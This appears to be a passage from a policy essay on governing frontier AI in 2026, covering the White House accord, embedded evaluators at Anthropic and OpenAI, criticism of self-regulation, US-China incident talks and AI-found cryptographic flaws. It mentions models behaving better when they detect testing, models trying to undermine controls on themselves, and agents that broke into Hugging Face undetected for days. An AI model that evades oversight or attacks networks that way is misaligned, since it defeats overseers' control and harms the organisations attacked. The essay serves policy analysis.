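Companies can also withdraw a promise when keeping it would put them at a competitive disadvantage. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a commitment to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping alone while competitors carried on would not help anyone. Models of racing predict this reasoning, and here it came from a company with a relatively strong record on safety. Voluntary pledges therefore work best for measures that put a company at little disadvantage when its rivals ignore them.

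### Self-regulation as federal policy

The US government responded to the incidents of summer 2026 with another set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence"). Mascellino describes its four layers of controls: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole system. The heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September.

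The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord does allow for the possibility that laws might eventually codify its measures, which the signatories and some of the president's advisers interpret differently. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", Basu reports, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

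Binding American rules on frontier safety have come from the states, and the Trump administration has tried to limit them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposals for a federal law that would override them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois stand unless a court or Congress acts.

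Supporters of pre-emption argue that one national rule is easier to follow than fifty. That is a reasonable concern about AI regulation in general but a weak one for frontier safety so far, because the three state laws resemble one another and mainly bind companies that can afford lawyers. In a passage from the second pacing essay, quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for carelessness even if they have complied with every regulation. The most important effect of pre-emption is on timing. If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal statute that took two years to take effect, the country would have fewer binding protections in the meantime than it has now.

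### Evaluators inside the companies

Only part of Amodei's three-step plan for pacing AI development has begun. He committed Anthropic to the first step, embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Joint limits on the pace need government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Coordination with authoritarian governments depends on talks between states.

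In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons for evaluators to work inside an AI company. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. An evaluator who receives a finished model shortly before its release can do little about any of these problems.

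In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It had started discussions with Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic kept the right to require redaction of certain sensitive findings.

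In its first reports, METR could publicly disagree with its host company, but redactions removed most of the key evidence from the report on the company's acceleration. However, METR had the right to tell readers that material had been redacted and whether the redactions mattered to its findings.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models behave or work internally. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo may publicly disclose the limits it worked under. Transluce has six weeks to judge how well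 OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but praises the choice of evaluators. He notes that OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord, which is less demanding than Altman's pledge.

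Short pilots are a reasonable way to learn how embedding should work but a poor way to catch incidents. If a serious incident is equally likely in any week of the year, a six-week visit has about a 12% chance of overlapping with it, and a four-month visit has about a 33% chance. At OpenAI in 2026, almost seven weeks passed between the first warning and the break-in at Hugging Face. A permanent team with access to the security alerts would have had a fair chance of raising the alarm if managers had been required to listen.

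Beyond these two companies, there has been more endorsement than action. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed pacing in September but did not help work out the details. Google, Meta and xAI have also promised independent auditors or evaluators by signing the accord.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposes five principles for turning the pledges into law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint, and pacing more generally. He also thinks voluntary steps spread through recruitment. When recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. This could work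 for measures that attract scarce engineers, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to delay a profitable model.

The pace of development has not visibly slowed. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) contrasted METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up with the calls for a slowdown. The finding does not show that a promise was broken, because Amodei had asked for a coordinated slowdown and METR's assessment covered only the first weeks after he did. The second test is whether anyone behaves differently, and so far the calls for pacing have changed who may look inside the companies much more than how fast the companies develop AI.

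### The charge of self-interest

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but thinks it is a mistake to let him shape the rules. Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Karpf thinks the company's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make rivals adopt tests and audits it already carries out.

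Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can punish a bank that obstructs them. An evaluator who sits beside engineers earning several times as much may start hoping for a job with the company. Karpf thinks the result would look more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron, than like modern bank supervision. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

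The arrangements address some of this criticism. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold its shares. OpenAI's terms include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which address the worry about evaluators seeking jobs there. Evaluators still depend on the companies, however, because each company chooses its evaluators, decides how long they stay and controls some of what they can publish.

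A law could fix that, and the Enron case is a fair precedent. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and set up a public board to inspect the auditors. A similar AI law could let a regulator approve evaluators, protect their access and settle disputes over redactions. Amodei's proposal goes partway, since he wants the government to require embedded evaluators. Karpf's claim that Amodei would trust the industry to regulate itself is therefore too strong, and self-regulation better describes the White House accord.

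Binding rules do not fully answer the objection, because self-interest can also influence what the rules contain. One way to check is to ask how much a proposal would burden the company that makes it. Compulsory audits would probably burden Anthropic less than its rivals, and export controls on chips hold back its Chinese competitors. But keeping companies fully liable for carelessness exposes Anthropic as much as anyone, and a 60- to 90-day wait before using a new model for research would hurt companies most if AI already speeds up their research a great deal, as it does at Anthropic. Since the proposals do not all favour Anthropic, legislators can take them as a starting point and look hardest at the parts that burden only others. Karpf also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing consumer and competition law more aggressively, which would need no help from the companies.

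### What governments have agreed between themselves

The UN has built institutions for discussion. Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in October 2023, all 193 member states adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, and the General Assembly established the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, 33 months after Guterres convened the advisory body, and the meeting had no power to bind anyone. It drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, Stokel-Walker reports.

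Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the calls for pacing were unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run. Member states cannot review the bodies' powers until 2027 or 2028. He also complained that technology companies call on governments to work together but do not take part meaningfully when the UN discusses AI. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants the UN to concentrate on what only it can do, such as sharing information about AI incidents across borders. This modest role suits an organisation that has nearly universal membership but little influence over the few companies that build frontier models.

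China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, sets out this approach in detail. It calls for widely accepted standards as soon as possible and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation. Amodei's third step combines talks with China and continued export controls. Each side is thus asking for cooperation on terms that the other partly objects to, which may limit early agreements to subjects unrelated to chips.

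At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi committed to talks on AI but set no limits on either country's AI. Both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, to meet by November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The leaders also agreed to meet again in November at the Asia-Pacific economic summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave little detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

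Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline connected leaders who knew roughly what their own forces were doing. In the Hugging Face attack, the company running the agents did not know for days that they were responsible, and its government could hardly have known sooner. If Chinese agents broke into an American hospital network, Beijing might sincerely but wrongly deny that they were responsible. The channel will be much more useful if both countries also require their developers to monitor agents and report incidents promptly.

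The agreement does well on timing because it came before any known AI incident between the two countries. It also resembles the duty to warn that governments accepted within months of Chernobyl. Whether it changes conduct will depend on what happens the first time one side has something embarrassing to report.

### A warning before the harm

The clearest case of cooperation ahead of harm is in cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that some of the cryptographic methods securing the internet have flaws, which each company's researchers had discovered independently during tests of unreleased models. Because these flaws are mathematical, a software patch cannot remove them. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public.

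The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December, federal agencies including the National Security Agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a family of newer methods based on different mathematics. The companies have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods, and they are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks of this kind. They also moved up their own migration to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

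Anthropic and OpenAI's handling of the encryption flaws was voluntary, quick and sensible, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust. The companies say they reported the flaws promptly, yet they are withholding the exact dates of discovery. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that one official notice described a significant threat while another found no immediate and widespread one. It also raises the concern that knowledge of where the internet's defences fail is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, did confirm that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

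Secrecy also helps only for a limited time. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, so a third developer with similar models could probably do the same. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months in this skill, as they reportedly do in general, they could find such weaknesses in the first half of 2027, around the time the two companies finish migrating. Most other organisations will take longer to migrate.

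A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows who remains exposed. Let x be the number of years for which a message must stay secret, y the years until its sender has migrated, and z the years until an attacker can break the old method. Some secrets will leak if

x + y > z,

because an attacker can record messages today and read them later. Suppose z is two years. A company that migrates in six months protects messages that need to stay secret for 18 months, but not medical records that must stay private for decades. A company that takes four years will spend the last two sending messages that an attacker can read at once. This applies only if the weaknesses affect encryption. If they affect digital signatures instead, old recordings are safe, and the danger is that someone could forge a software update or a payment after z years.

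The companies quote the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That argument is in some tension with Amodei's case for pacing, since the general progress that makes a model better at mathematics also makes it better at breaking ciphers. It is convincing against a few American companies refusing to look for weaknesses, but less so against a slowdown that included their rivals, because the adversaries' models would then improve more slowly too and everyone would have longer to migrate.

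Several features made cooperation easy here. Only two companies and a few governments had to keep the secret, and a tested remedy already existed. Nobody involved stood to gain from a broken internet, and the companies lost only some scientific credit by delaying publication. Other AI dangers share these features to different degrees.

| Danger | Who has to act | Ready remedy | Shared interest |
|---|---|---|---|
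| Weak cryptography | Few to keep the secret, millions to migrate | Yes, since 2024 | Strong |
| Help with biological weapons | Few, until open-weight models catch up | Partial: withholding knowledge and screening users | Strong |
| Agents that misbehave | Each frontier developer | Partial: monitoring and isolation, but no reliable cure | Mixed, because precautions slow a company down |
| Progress too fast for safety research | Few companies, but in rival countries | None that inspectors have tested at scale | Weak, because a cheat gains a lead |

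The cryptography case is therefore a good model for sharing information about particular dangers, including biological ones, but a poor one for limiting the pace of development. Companies can tell a government about a weakness without falling behind their rivals, but a company that slows down can't be sure its rivals will do the same.

The remedy is the feature governments can do most to create. In 2016, when nobody knew when a quantum computer would threaten existing cryptography, the US standards agency, NIST, asked cryptographers for methods that would resist one. It published the first standards in August 2024. Because of that work, organisations had something safer to move to when AI found weaknesses in the old methods before quantum computers did. There has been no comparable programme to develop methods for verifying limits on AI development.
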